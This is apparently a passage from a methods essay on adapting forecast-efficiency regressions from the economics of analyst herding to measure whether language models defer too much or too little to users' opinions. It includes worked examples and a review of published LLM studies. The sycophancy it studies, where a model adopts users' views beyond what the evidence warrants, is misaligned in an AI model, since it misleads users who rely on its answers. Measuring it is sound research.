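Chen and Jiang applied both tests to 1,367,599 quarterly earnings forecasts, which 5,306 analysts made for 3,195 firms between 1985 and 2001. They calculated the consensus by averaging the forecasts that other analysts had issued at least a day earlier, with more weight on recent ones. Firms in the same industry often have surprises in the same quarter, so the forecasts are not independent. Chen and Jiang therefore grouped the forecasts by industry and quarter, which reduced the effective sample size to about 4,500.

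| Forecasts | Slope | Implied *k*/*h* | Share that overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.19 | 1.23 | 50.6% |
| Above the consensus | 0.75 | 4.00 | 67.4% |
| Below the consensus | −0.14 | 0.88 | 41.2% |

On average, the analysts gave their own information about 23% more weight than was efficient. The sign test gives much weaker support for this, and Chen and Jiang call the difference between 50.6% and 50% economically negligible. The difference between good and bad news is much larger. Analysts relied far too much on their own view when they were more optimistic than the consensus, and slightly too little when they were more pessimistic. Chen and Jiang describe the slope of 0.75 as overweighting by 75%, but in their formula it means that the actual weight, *k*, is four times the efficient one. If *k* is at most 1, this is possible only when the efficient weight is 0.25 or less.

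Analysts might do this because they are overconfident, or because they gain from standing out and from pleasing the managers of the firms they cover. The slope alone can't separate these explanations, so Chen and Jiang let it vary with characteristics of the analyst and the forecast, by multiplying the deviation by each characteristic in the regression. Analysts favoured good news more if their employer did investment banking business with the firm. They misweighted less early in their careers and shortly before the earnings came out, when mistakes probably hurt them more. Among analysts with similar track records, the less able ones overweighted their own information more, which Chen and Jiang take as a sign that analysts know their ability and that the weak ones are gambling. They conclude that incentives matter more than honest misjudgement. If so, some of the analysts' optimism is sycophancy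 toward the firms' managers.

### A herding test that allows for shared optimism

The figures for overshooting above and below the consensus may have a simpler explanation. If analysts are optimistic about everything, most of their forecasts will be too high, whatever weights they use. Forecasts above the consensus will then overshoot often and forecasts below it rarely. An unexpected recession would have the same effect.

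Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They wanted to know whether analysts herd, meaning that they publish forecasts closer to the consensus than their information warrants. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, explain the test clearly. It averages two conditional probabilities:

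*S* = ½ [P(*z* < *f* | *f* > *u*) + P(*z* > *f* | *f* < *u*)].

Bernhardt and colleagues' test statistic, *S*, is the average of two probabilities: that a forecast above the consensus turns out too high, and that a forecast below it turns out too low. Forecasts that were exactly right are left out. Efficient forecasts have an *S* of 0.5. Herding lowers it, and anti-herding, which means exaggerating one's differences from the consensus, raises it. If a recession raises the first probability from 50% to 60% and lowers the second to 40%, *S* doesn't change. Bernhardt and colleagues say the test is also robust to correlated information among analysts and to new information arriving between forecasts. They found that analysts anti-herd.

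Chen and Jiang's figures give an *S* of about (67.4% + 41.2%)/2 = 54.3%, which is clearer evidence of overweighting than their overall 50.6%. The overall figure is lower because nearly two thirds of the forecasts must have been below the consensus, where overshooting was rarer. But *S* can't detect the optimistic weighting that Chen and Jiang found, because such weighting also pushes the two probabilities in opposite directions. Detecting it requires the separate regressions, whose intercepts absorb any constant optimism about a firm.

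Pierdzioch and colleagues applied the test to more than 20,000 forecasts of housing starts. They found anti-herding in all three countries studied, and in Canada and the United States stronger anti-herding was associated with less accurate forecasts. However, the forecasters submitted their forecasts at the same time, so they may not have known the consensus they were supposedly moving away from.

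In most studies of professional forecasters, researchers have to guess what the forecasters saw. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* (2021) uses an Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts that controlled what participants learned about the consensus. It reports significant anti-herding, though less when inflation was lower. This design is the closest to an experiment with a language model, where the researcher writes the prompt and knows exactly which opinion it contains.

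Some herding tests measure whether forecasters move towards the consensus but not whether this makes them less accurate. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, compared such tests with one based on forecast errors, using forecasts for nine currencies with data up to 2024. When they related forecasters' revisions to the forecasters' distance from the current consensus, 86% of cases suggested herding. This fell to 44% when they used the previous consensus instead. In a regression of forecast errors, 51% of cases showed neither herding nor anti-herding, and most of the rest showed anti-herding. A test based on movement alone has the same weakness as a flip rate, because only the errors can show whether a forecaster moved too far.

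### Regressing errors on revisions

When there is no consensus to compare with, researchers can use a forecaster's own previous forecast of the same quantity. The algebra stays the same, with the previous forecast as *u* and the new information as *m*. The slope of the error on the revision is 1 − *h*/*k*, where *k* is now the weight on the new information. Economists who use this regression usually define the error as the outcome minus the forecast, which reverses the sign, so a negative slope in the results below means that forecasters overreact to new information.

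Coibion and Gorodnichenko popularised the regression in 2015 using average forecasts. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, ran it on US inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1970 to 2020. The slope was 1.118 for the average forecast, which suggests strong underreaction, but −0.199 for individual forecasters, which suggests that they gave new information about 25% too much weight.

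These results are compatible. Suppose inflation is about to rise by one percentage point and each forecaster gets a different noisy signal of this. If the signals deserve only half weight, efficient forecasters will raise their forecasts by half a point on average, because the noise in their signals cancels out. The average forecast will then be half a point too low, so the slope for averages will be 0.5/0.5 = 1, while the individual slope will be zero. Testing whether forecasters weigh information efficiently therefore requires individual forecasts. Averaging the answers of several language models that had different information would likewise make efficient models appear to underreact.

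For a language model, the natural previous forecast is its own forecast, *m*, and the new information is the stated opinion, *u*. The revision is then *f* − *m* = (1 − *k*)(*u* − *m*), and going back to the error defined as *f* − *z*, the slope is

(*h* − *k*) / (1 − *k*).

A positive slope now means over-deference, the reverse of its meaning in Chen and Jiang's regression. The two regressions also have different blind spots. A model that always adopts the opinion has no deviations from it but large revisions, while a model that never moves has no revisions but large deviations. Using the revision requires measuring *m*, which is impossible with an analyst who publishes only one number but feasible with a model. (Probabilities and yes/no outcomes need some further changes.)

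### Overreacting to some signals and underreacting to others

Efficiency also implies that no public information a forecaster knew should predict their errors. Broer and Kohlhas tested this by regressing errors on one public signal at a time. For inflation forecasts four quarters ahead, the slope on the previous consensus was −0.192, so forecasts tended to be too high when the consensus had been high. Forecasters also overreacted to the latest inflation figures, but they underreacted to changes in the exchange rate and in unemployment. Forecasters can therefore overreact on average while underreacting to some signals. Their response to the consensus also varied with the horizon, since the slope for forecasts two quarters ahead was 0.111, an underreaction.

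Forecasters can overreact to the consensus and still rely too much on their own information. Broer and Kohlhas also found that forecasts strayed too far from the previous consensus, as Chen and Jiang would predict. The two findings seem to conflict, perhaps because Chen and Jiang's model has only two weights, which must add up to 1. Real forecasters have other information, such as inflation's long-run average. They can neglect this and give too much weight to both the consensus and their private information, with the larger excess on their private information. The same could happen with a language model that becomes more extreme after reading any opinion, and a regression with only *f* − *u* in it would miss this.

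Broer and Kohlhas attribute the pattern to overconfidence, which has two opposite effects on how forecasters use a consensus. A forecaster who underestimates other people's information trusts the consensus too little. But they also expect the consensus to respond only weakly to news, so when it moves, they overestimate how big the news was.

Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, had a better measure of what forecasters knew. The survey form shows the latest official figures beside the boxes for forecasts, so forecasters can hardly avoid seeing them. Adam and colleagues compared these figures with each forecaster's earlier predictions to measure how much of the public information was news to that person. They then split each forecast revision into parts due to public news, the forecaster's earlier beliefs, and everything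 else, which they interpret as private information. Forecasters stuck too closely to their earlier beliefs for all variables and horizons, and overreacted to private information for most. They usually underreacted to public news.

A model in which forecasters underestimate the noise in their private information reproduces all three patterns. The estimated standard deviation of the noise is two to five times what forecasters believe. This diagnosis differs from Chen and Jiang's, but the forecasters' incentives also differ. The Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes individual forecasts anonymously, so its participants have less reason to show off or please anyone.

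### Do people follow others when they should?

Laboratory experiments on information cascades avoid the career concerns that can affect professional forecasters, because participants are paid for guessing correctly. Each participant gets a private signal about which of two states is true, such as the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. They also see earlier participants' guesses before making their own. Sometimes the earlier guesses are strong enough evidence that a participant should go against their own signal.

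Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 such experiments and used the data to estimate how often each choice would have been correct. This standard doesn't assume that the other participants were rational. When the evidence favoured following others, participants usually failed to do so. The average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2:1, although anything above 1:1 should have been enough.

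In a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) confirmed this bias but found that it was smaller. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the private signals from the experimental data, although the experimenters had set it themselves and told participants what it was. The estimates were noisy because many situations had few observations. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who sometimes made random mistakes but had no bias towards their own signals, Weizsäcker's method made these players look biased too. Using the true reliabilities and 30,683 decisions, they found that participants began to follow others when their own signal had a 61% probability of being wrong, not 68%. When participants should have followed others, they made the better choice only 60% of the time but still earned 87% of what they could have. They made the better choice 92% of the time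 when they should have followed their own signal. Tests of language models should, where possible, use stated opinions whose reliability the researcher knows, because a noisy estimate of that reliability can make a model look stubborn when it isn't.

Experiments on advice give similar results. Participants answer a question, see someone else's answer and then revise their own, so researchers can observe all of *m*, *u* and *f*. If adviser and participant are equally well informed, the participant should usually move halfway towards the adviser's answer. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) reviews 40 such experiments. In all of them, participants moved less than halfway in at least one condition, usually the baseline. Across this and four other kinds of task, there were 45 studies in which people used information from others too little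 and four in which they used it too much. A language model that treated opinions the way people do would therefore defer too little, whereas the usual worry about sycophancy is that models defer too much.

### Efficiency tests on language models

Economists have started to run efficiency tests on language models, but mostly by giving them numbers to extrapolate rather than opinions to weigh. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave models charts of simulated series in which each value was a fraction ρ of the previous value plus a random shock. The best forecast of the next value is ρ times the latest one, so the latest value is useless when ρ is 0 and should be repeated when ρ is 1. They generated 100 series for each of six values of ρ and asked for forecasts over five rounds. Regressing the forecasts on the latest value gives the ρ implied by the model's forecasts.

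When forecasting one step ahead, the large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave the latest value a weight close to the true ρ. The models that Bini and colleagues class as smaller (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) gave it too much weight, especially when ρ was low. People make the same mistake in this task. The large models also made this mistake when forecasting five steps ahead, or when the prompt included more detail about the process behind the series. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the gap between large and small models may be different today.

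In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) regressed errors on revisions for a similar task with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The slope rose steadily from −0.456 when ρ was 0 to −0.260 when ρ was 1. They interpret this as overreaction, as in the human data. Telling the model it was a sophisticated rational investor made almost no difference. Explicitly warning it against extrapolation helped somewhat, with slopes from −0.438 to −0.150. Fine-tuning it on about 30,000 examples of rational forecasts worked much better. On new series, the slopes were between −0.073 and −0.027, and none was significantly different from zero.

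The original slopes may partly reflect inconsistency, though. When ρ is 0, the best forecast never changes, so every revision is a mistake. A model whose forecasts varied randomly around the best one, without reacting to the latest value, would have a slope of about −0.5. As ρ rises, news accounts for more of each revision, and the slope would move towards zero, as it did for Qwen. Random variation in the forecasts doesn't bias the slope when the forecasts themselves are regressed on past data, as in the regression Bini and colleagues used. Gao and colleagues ran this kind of regression in a second experiment, on forecasts of monthly stock returns. The model raised its forecast by 0.39 percentage points for each extra percentage point of return in the latest month, which random variation can't explain.

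The choice of test can also change which model looks best. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had six models trade in a simulated market and predict its prices. GPT-3.5 had the largest average error when predicting the next price, an overestimate of 2.41 for an asset worth 14, while GPT-4o's average error was 0.04. Yet GPT-3.5 did best on a test of whether a trader's last error predicted the next one. A forecaster who is always too high by the same amount will pass this test, because the regression's intercept absorbs the constant error. Henning and colleagues also counted a trader as passing whenever the slope was not statistically significant. With at most 30 trading periods, very noisy errors make a pass more likely.

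## Running the regressions on a language model's answers

A researcher who studies stock analysts sees only the forecasts they publish. With a language model, the researcher can ask a question without someone's opinion in the prompt to get the model's own forecast, *m*, and ask it again with the opinion to get the final forecast, *f*. Participants in advice experiments also give both forecasts, but they remember their first answer and may feel committed to it. A model has no access to an earlier conversation unless the researcher puts it in the prompt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They recorded how confident Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, was in its first answer, then gave it advice in a prompt that hid that answer.

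The researcher also chooses the opinion. Analysts and the consensus usually respond to the same news, making it hard to tell whether the consensus moved an analyst or the news moved both. If a researcher draws opinions at random and keeps the rest of the prompt the same, only the opinion can explain why the model's average answer changes. The opinions still need some connection to the truth, because if they are pure noise, the efficient weight on the model's own forecast, *h*, is 1, and the experiment can detect over-deference but not under-deference. The model also needs some indication of how reliable the opinions are, because forecast efficiency concerns only information the forecaster had.

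### Three regressions

For each question, the researcher should

1. ask the model without any opinion and record *m*,
2. draw an opinion, *u*, at random, ask again in a new conversation that includes it, and record *f*, and
3. look up the outcome, *z*.

The researcher then runs three regressions across all the questions. Each has an intercept and uses *u* − *m*, the user's opinion minus the model's own forecast, as the explanatory variable.

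| Regression | Dependent variable | Slope | Meaning of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | *f* − *m* | 1 − *k* | The weight the model gives the opinion |
| Outcome | *z* − *m* | 1 − *h* | The weight the opinion deserves |
| Error | *z* − *f* | *k* − *h* | The difference between the two |

The slopes follow from Chen and Jiang's equations for the final forecast and the best estimate of the outcome. Subtracting *m* from each gives *f* − *m* = (1 − *k*)(*u* − *m*) and an expected *z* − *m* of (1 − *h*)(*u* − *m*). The difference between the two is

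E[*z* − *f* | *m*, *u*] = (*k* − *h*)(*u* − *m*).

A positive slope in the error regression means under-deference, because the outcome tends to lie further towards the opinion than the final forecast does, so the model should have moved more. A negative slope means over-deference. Chen and Jiang's slope has the same sign as this one, but regressing *f* − *z* on the revision, *f* − *m*, gives a slope with the opposite sign.

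When all three regressions use the same data, the slope of the error regression equals the slope of the outcome regression minus the slope of the movement regression. The error regression is still worth running because its standard error shows directly whether the difference between *k* and *h* could be due to chance.

Researchers who study advice often calculate a weight for each case instead, by dividing *f* − *m* by *u* − *m*. *Human aversion?* (2025) does something similar for a language model that combines predictions from people and machines. These ratios become enormous when the opinion is close to the model's own forecast, whereas a regression gives those cases very little influence. A regression can also handle several opinions at once. In an experiment with human forecasters, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) fitted weights of 0.35 on the participants' initial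 forecasts, 0.37 on advice from an "enterprise" AI and 0.28 on advice from a "personal" one.

Random variation in *f* makes the slopes less precise but doesn't bias them, because *f*, unlike in Chen and Jiang's regression, is not part of the explanatory variable. (Random variation in *m* remains a problem, since *m* is on both sides.)

### An example with an efficient weight of 0.25

Suppose the model's own forecast of a footbridge's length is 60 metres and the user says 80. Over many such questions, the model's errors have a variance of 300 and the user's a variance of 100, and the errors are independent. The efficient weights are then 100 / (300 + 100) = 0.25 on the model's own forecast and 0.75 on the user's opinion, so the best final forecast is 75 metres. The weight on the user's opinion is the slope of the outcome regression.

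| *k* | Final forecast | Movement slope | Error slope, *k* − *h* | Chen and Jiang's slope, 1 − *h*/*k* | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 m | 1.00 | −0.25 | undefined | 100 |
| 0.10 | 78 m | 0.90 | −0.15 | −1.5 | 84 |
| 0.25 | 75 m | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.50 | 70 m | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.5 | 100 |
| 1.00 | 60 m | 0 | +0.75 | +0.75 | 300 |

A model with *k* = 0.10 over-defers, and one with *k* = 0.50 under-defers. Their slopes in Chen and Jiang's regression are −1.5 and +0.5, which makes the over-deferring model look much worse, although its weight is closer to the efficient one and its forecasts are more accurate. This happens because the slope divides by *k*, which is small for a model that mostly follows the user. For a model that always copies the user, *k* is zero and the slope is undefined. The error slope is defined even for that model, at −0.25, and is +0.75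 for a model that ignores every opinion.

The error slope can also be used to calculate how much error misweighting adds. Compared with efficient weighting, misweighting raises the average squared error by (*k* − *h*)² times the average of (*u* − *m*)². Here that average is 400, so the increase is 0.15² × 400 = 9 for the over-deferring model and 0.25² × 400 = 25 for the under-deferring one. The under-deferring model does no better than one that repeats what the user said.

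If the questions have different units, the researcher should first put the answers on a common scale, for example by taking logarithms. Otherwise a few questions with very large numbers will determine the result.

### Yes/no questions

For yes/no questions, the final forecast is a probability and the outcome is 0 or 1. An efficient forecast still has a slope of zero in the error regression, because nothing the model knew can predict its errors. But a weighted average is often the wrong way to combine two probabilities. Suppose yes and no start out equally likely, and the model and the user each have independent evidence that makes yes 70% likely. The combined evidence makes yes 84% likely, but any weighted average of 70% and 70% is 70%. A model that stays at 70% is making a mistake, and the error regression will miss it because *u* − *m* is zero.

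It is better to work in log-odds, where independent evidence adds up. Writing L(*p*) for the log-odds of *p*, the researcher runs two regressions:

log-odds that *z* is 1 = *a* + *g*<sub>m</sub>L(*m*) + *g*<sub>u</sub>L(*u*)

L(*f*) = *c* + *b*<sub>m</sub>L(*m*) + *b*<sub>u</sub>L(*u*) + error.

The first is a logistic regression, and its weights, *g*, are the ones that best predict the outcome. The second is an ordinary regression, and its weights, *b*, are the ones that best reproduce the model's final forecast. An efficient model has the same weights in both. Unlike *k* and 1 − *k*, these weights need not add up to 1. With independent, calibrated forecasts and even starting odds, *g*<sub>m</sub> and *g*<sub>u</sub> are both 1. The efficient and actual weights on this scale are the model's shares of the totals:

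*h* = *g*<sub>m</sub> / (*g*<sub>m</sub> + *g*<sub>u</sub>) and *k* = *b*<sub>m</sub> / (*b*<sub>m</sub> + *b*<sub>u</sub>).

Users often just say yes or no, in which case the researcher can replace L(*u*) with +1 for yes and −1 for no. If the user's errors are independent of the model's, *g*<sub>u</sub> is then the log-odds that the user is right, which is 1.39 for a user who is right 80% of the time. The shares above no longer mean much because the two variables have different units, but the researcher can still compare *b*<sub>u</sub>/*b*<sub>m</sub> with *g*<sub>u</sub>/*g*<sub>m</sub>.

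Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds. Replacing 100% with 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9, so this arbitrary choice can change the slopes. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which compares ChatGPT's probability judgements with people's, takes an answer of 0 or 1 to mean only that the belief was beyond some threshold. It estimates the thresholds from the most extreme of the other answers.

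Chen and Jiang's sign test relies on efficient forecasts overshooting half the time, which they need not do on yes/no questions. Suppose the user says 50% and the model's final forecast is an efficient 80%. The forecast is above the opinion, so it overshoots only when the answer is no, which happens 20% of the time. If the user had said 90%, the same forecast would be below the opinion and would overshoot 80% of the time. Bernhardt and colleagues' statistic, which averages the overshoot rates for forecasts above and below the opinion, has the same problem. If the user always says 50%, efficient forecasts of 80% and 20% both overshoot 20% of the time, so the statistic is 0.2 and the model appears to herd strongly.

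One can repair the sign test by replacing 50% with the overshoot rate that the forecasts imply, which is 1 − *f* for a forecast *f* above the user's opinion and *f* for one below it. For example, forecasts of 80% that are above the opinion should overshoot 20% of the time. If they overshoot 35% of the time, the model has moved too far from the user's opinion.

### Telling overconfidence from misweighting

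A model can give the user the right weight relative to its own view and still be too sure of the result. In that case, both of the weights that reproduce *f* are too large by the same factor. If both are too small, the model is hedging. Misweighting means the ratio of the two weights is wrong.

In the next example, the weights that best predict the outcome are 0.3 on the model's own log-odds and 0.9 on the user's, so *h* is again 0.25.

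| Model | *b*<sub>m</sub>, *b*<sub>u</sub> | *k* | *f* when *m* = 40%, *u* = 80% | *f* when *m* = 80%, *u* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0.30, 0.90 | 0.25 | 76% | 51% |
| Overconfident | 0.60, 1.80 | 0.25 | 90% | 53% |
| Hedging | 0.15, 0.45 | 0.25 | 64% | 51% |
| Over-deferring | 0.12, 1.08 | 0.10 | 81% | 43% |
| Under-deferring | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.50 | 64% | 64% |

When the user says 80%, the hedging model and the under-deferring model both answer 64%. The overconfident model appears to be the most sycophantic, since its forecast is higher than the user's. Telling these models apart requires other questions. When the two forecasts are swapped, only the hedging and overconfident models, of the four, are almost right.

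Language models may hedge their answers. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report in *AIA Forecaster* that language models often forecast something like 60% for events whose true probability is about 85%, which is less than a quarter of the correct value in log-odds. A researcher who measured only how far such a model moves towards users might conclude that it was stubborn.

Overconfidence in the model's *own* forecast instead lowers the efficient weight. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide Gemma 3 12B's log-odds by 3.3 to calibrate it on questions about the latitude of cities. If the raw log-odds of such a model are used as its own forecast, the weight that best predicts the outcome is about 0.3 even when there is no opinion.

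This matters for interpreting *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), a very large study of how models combine their own answers with other people's. Kawada and Kellis measured the probabilities that nine open-weight models gave to various answers to arithmetic problems, before and after the prompt proposed one of the answers. For the log-odds of the proposed answer relative to the correct one, they regressed the values after the proposal on the values before it. By Bayes' rule the slope should be 1, because new evidence adds to the earlier log-odds without shrinking them. The slopes were between 0.30 and 0.85 when the proposal came from a user, and lower still, between 0.00 and 0.44, when it came from a tool such as a calculator.

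Kawada and Kellis conclude that every model discounts its own prior view. That description is surely right, but the discounting isn't necessarily a mistake. If a model's original log-odds were three times too large and its final ones were calibrated, a slope of about 0.3 would be appropriate. If the final log-odds were also three times too large, that slope would be too low. To tell which case applies, one has to compare both the original and final log-odds with the outcomes.

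### Errors that the model and the user share

The footbridge example assumed independent errors, but a model and its user may have read the same wrong article. If the errors have variances *V*<sub>m</sub> and *V*<sub>u</sub> and covariance *C*, the efficient weight is

*h* = (*V*<sub>u</sub> − *C*) / (*V*<sub>m</sub> + *V*<sub>u</sub> − 2*C*).

With variances of 300 and 100 and a correlation of 0.5, *C* is 87 and *h* falls from 0.25 to 0.06. A model with *k* = 0.10, which over-deferred when the errors were independent, now under-defers slightly. When the model and the user share errors, each has less to add to the other's view, and *h* falls because the user is the more accurate of the two. (If they are equally accurate, *h* stays at 0.5 whatever the correlation.) At a correlation of about 0.58, *h* reaches zero and the model should adopt the user's figure.

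The outcome regression needs no correction for shared errors, because it estimates *h* from actual outcomes. A researcher who calculates *h* from each party's accuracy has to assume how much their errors overlap, and in this example the conclusion depends on that assumption. The regression estimate applies only to users like those in the experiment, though. Opinions produced by a random number generator will have errors that are independent of the model's, whereas real users' errors may not be.

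In log-odds, shared evidence lowers the total of the outcome weights. If the model and the user both give 70% because of the same article, the answer should stay at 70%, so *g*<sub>m</sub> and *g*<sub>u</sub> add up to 1 instead of 2. A model that adds the two log-odds anyway counts the article twice and gives 84%, even though the ratio of its weights may be correct.

When there are more than two possible answers, it also matters which mistakes people tend to make. In Kawada and Kellis's formula, a user with reliability *r* who names one answer should multiply its odds against another by

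*r* / (1 − *r*) ÷ *q*,

where *q* is the probability that a mistaken user would give the named answer if the other one were true. Take a question with four options and a user who is right 80% of the time. If mistaken users choose evenly among the three wrong options, *q* is 1/3 and the odds should rise by a factor of 12. If 90% of them fall for the same wrong option, naming that option should raise its odds by a factor of only 4.4.

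The models in Kawada and Kellis's study were particularly likely to accept a user's wrong answer when it was the mistake they most often made themselves. Gemma 4 31B accepted its most common wrong answer in 65% of trials, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers that it had not given on its own. Some difference is rational, because an answer that already seemed likely needs less support. But if the user is prone to the same mistake, the model should also treat the proposal as weaker evidence, and a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether it did.

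### How many questions the test needs

For numerical questions, the sign test remains useful as a check that a few huge errors can't distort. It needs a lot of data, however. To have an 80% chance of telling an overshoot rate of 55% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

independent cases. Detecting a rate of 52% would take 4,900.

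The error regression is more efficient because it uses the size of each error as well as its sign. The number of cases it needs is about

7.84 × *V*<sub>e</sub> / (slope² × *V*<sub>d</sub>),

where *V*<sub>e</sub> is the variance of the errors that remain after the regression and *V*<sub>d</sub> is the variance of *u* − *m*. In the original footbridge example, these are 75 and 400. An overshoot rate of 55% corresponds there to *k* = 0.32, which the regression could detect with about 310 cases. It would need only about 65 to detect over-deference at *k* = 0.10.

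Yes/no questions need far more data because each outcome is noisy. If the remaining error variance is 0.2 and *u* − *m* has a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting an error slope of 0.15 takes about 770 cases. Even a large set may leave *h* uncertain. Alur and colleagues estimated the weights that best combined their system's forecasts with prediction-market prices on a benchmark of 1,610 questions. The system's forecasts got a weight of 0.33, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 0.47. Given that interval, a model that gave its own view a weight of 0.15 or 0.45 could be efficient.

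Showing the model many opinions on each question helps to estimate *k*, since the movement regression doesn't involve the outcome. It helps much less with *h*, because the outcome and the model's own forecast are the same in every row for a question. If there are 200 questions with ten opinions each, and results for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 rows contain about as much information about an average, such as an overshoot rate, as 2,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 364 independent rows. Once *k* is reasonably precise, the researcher should use the remaining budget for new questions.

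The researcher should therefore cluster standard errors by question, or resample whole questions and recalculate *k* − *h* each time. Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials and clustered by question. Their comparison of tools and users covers between 1,052 and 1,493 questions per model. Related questions, such as twenty that depend on the same election, belong in a single cluster.

### Reading the results

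| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| The error slope is close to zero, with a narrow confidence interval | The model gives opinions about the right weight on average |
| The error slope is positive | Under-deference |
| The error slope is negative | Over-deference |
| The movement slope is zero and the outcome slope is positive | The model ignores useful opinions |
| The movement slope is positive and the outcome slope is zero | The model follows opinions that add nothing |
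| The outcome slope is above 1 | The user is more accurate and shares many of the model's errors, so the best forecast lies slightly beyond the opinion |
| Both log-odds weights are too large, in the right ratio | The model is overconfident but doesn't misweight the opinion |
| Both log-odds weights are too small, in the right ratio | The model hedges but doesn't misweight the opinion |
| The confidence interval for the error slope is wide and includes zero | There are too few questions to tell |

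These results are averages, so a model that over-defers on some questions and under-defers on others can have an error slope of zero. Detecting this pattern requires a separate analysis.

### What researchers have published

No published study appears to have run the full test on users' opinions, which requires measuring the model's own forecast first and estimating the efficient weight from outcomes. Several have done parts of it.

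Botas and colleagues' Pander Score is close to the movement half of the test, and Alur and colleagues' regression is the outcome half. In their study of in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues told models what percentage of previous questions a source had answered correctly, and varied that percentage. Models adopted the source's answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher, as they should. But the source's answer was always wrong in that experiment, so the outcomes can't show how much more often models should have adopted it.

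Atwell and colleagues set a standard for how much a model should update. They ask the model for the probability of an outcome and for how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true or false, then apply Bayes' rule to these numbers. The calculation includes the evidence but not the user's opinion, so the standard in effect gives the opinion no weight. With Claude Haiku 4.5, adding the user's opinion increased the typical distance from this standard by 0.032 where the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and reduced it by 0.091 where the model had underreacted. These figures show whether the opinion moved the model away from its own stated reasoning, but not whether the user was worth listening to.

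*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses a real efficiency test that doesn't need outcomes. If a model updates rationally, its current belief should not predict which way it will change its mind. The paper regresses the change in belief during reasoning on the initial belief, and finds that models usually became more convinced of whatever they had leaned towards. Where outcomes were available, a higher score went with less accurate forecasts. Applied to users' opinions, though, this test would miss many failures. A model that ignores every user passes because it never changes its belief. A model also passes if users' opinions average out to its own forecast, because the expected change is then zero however much weight it gives them.

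*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) also compares how far models' answers moved with how far they should have moved, but in response to a user's attitude instead of an opinion about facts. Models gave investment advice to users who had answered a question about their tolerance for risk. Such answers are noisy, so by the study's calculation models should give only 0.33 of the full response, meaning the response that a perfectly measured attitude would warrant. Seven models gave between 0.77 and 1.00 of it. The study based the full response on how the models behaved under an explicit instruction, which is debatable, but the gap is large.

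The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes closest to this test. They gave Gemma 3 12B a choice of two latitudes for a city, recorded its calibrated confidence, and then told it what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence in that answer fell 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule implied if the advice disagreed, and rose 1.095 times as much as the rule implied if the advice agreed. A single weight on advice can't describe both changes, so a researcher should run the regressions separately for opinions that agree and disagree with the model's first answer.

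Gemma's over-deference was obvious even without the ratios. An ideal Bayesian would switch to opposing advice only if its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched more than half the time until its confidence reached 0.92 when the adviser was described as 60% accurate, and 0.77 when the adviser was described as 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin flip.

The adviser was fictional, however, and Kumaran and colleagues chose its answer to agree or disagree with Gemma's regardless of the truth. They had aimed for questions that Gemma would get right about 75% of the time, so opposing advice was correct only about a quarter of the time, even when the prompt described the adviser as 90% accurate. An outcome regression on these data would imply that Gemma should have ignored most of the opposing advice, but the prompt gave Gemma no sign of this. Their benchmark therefore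 relies on the stated accuracy, and it treats the adviser's errors as independent of Gemma's although, according to the prompt, both models had trained on the same dataset. To estimate the efficient weight from outcomes, a researcher needs opinions whose actual accuracy matches the accuracy stated in the prompt.

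## Choosing the opinions the model is shown

User reliability is the most important design choice in an efficiency test because it largely determines how much weight an opinion deserves. The model also needs a way to know how reliable the users are. A researcher can state this in the prompt, give the model a track record to learn from, or use real people's opinions with their real accuracy.

### Stating reliability in the prompt

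The cheapest method is to add a sentence such as "This user answers 80% of questions like this correctly". The sentence has to be true. For each question, a random draw should decide whether the user names the correct option, whatever the model itself answered. Suppose the model gets 70% of 1,000 four-option questions right, the user gets 80% right, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options:

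| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 560 | 140 |
| Model wrong | 240 | 60 |

The model and the user pick the same wrong option on 20 of the remaining 60 questions, so they disagree on 420 questions in total. The user is right on 240 of those, or 57%. If the researcher instead picks opinions to contradict the model, the user's accuracy will depend on how often the model is wrong, and the sentence in the prompt will usually be false.

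A stated reliability also provides a benchmark for each answer. When mistakes are spread evenly over four options, the formula from Kawada and Kellis multiplies the odds of the option the user names by 3*r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the user's reliability. Here is what that means for an option to which the model had given 10%:

| Stated reliability | Change in log-odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
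| 5% | −1.85 | 2% |
| 25% | 0 | 10% |
| 50% | +1.10 | 25% |
| 80% | +2.48 | 57% |
| 95% | +4.04 | 86% |

A user who is right 25% of the time is guessing, so the model should ignore them. If a user is right only 5% of the time, an option becomes less likely to be correct when they name it.

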